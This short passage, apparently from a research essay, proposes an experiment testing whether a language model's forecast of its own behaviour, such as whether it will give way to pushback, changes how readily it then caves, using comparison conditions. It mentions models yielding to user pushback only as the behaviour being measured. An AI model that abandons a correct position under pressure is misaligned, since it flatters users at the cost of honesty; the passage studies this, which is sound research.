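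An experiment could measure how strongly a model's forecasts about its own behavior affect what it then does. Researchers would ask a model whether it would give way to pushback, then push back in the same conversation. They would compare the result with conversations in which the model had made no forecast, and with others in which the same forecast appeared as a statement about a different model. If the model gave way less often only after forecasting its own behavior, the forecast would be acting somewhat like a commitment. If any text about standing firm had the same effect, the model would just be continuing in a way consistent with the earlier text.
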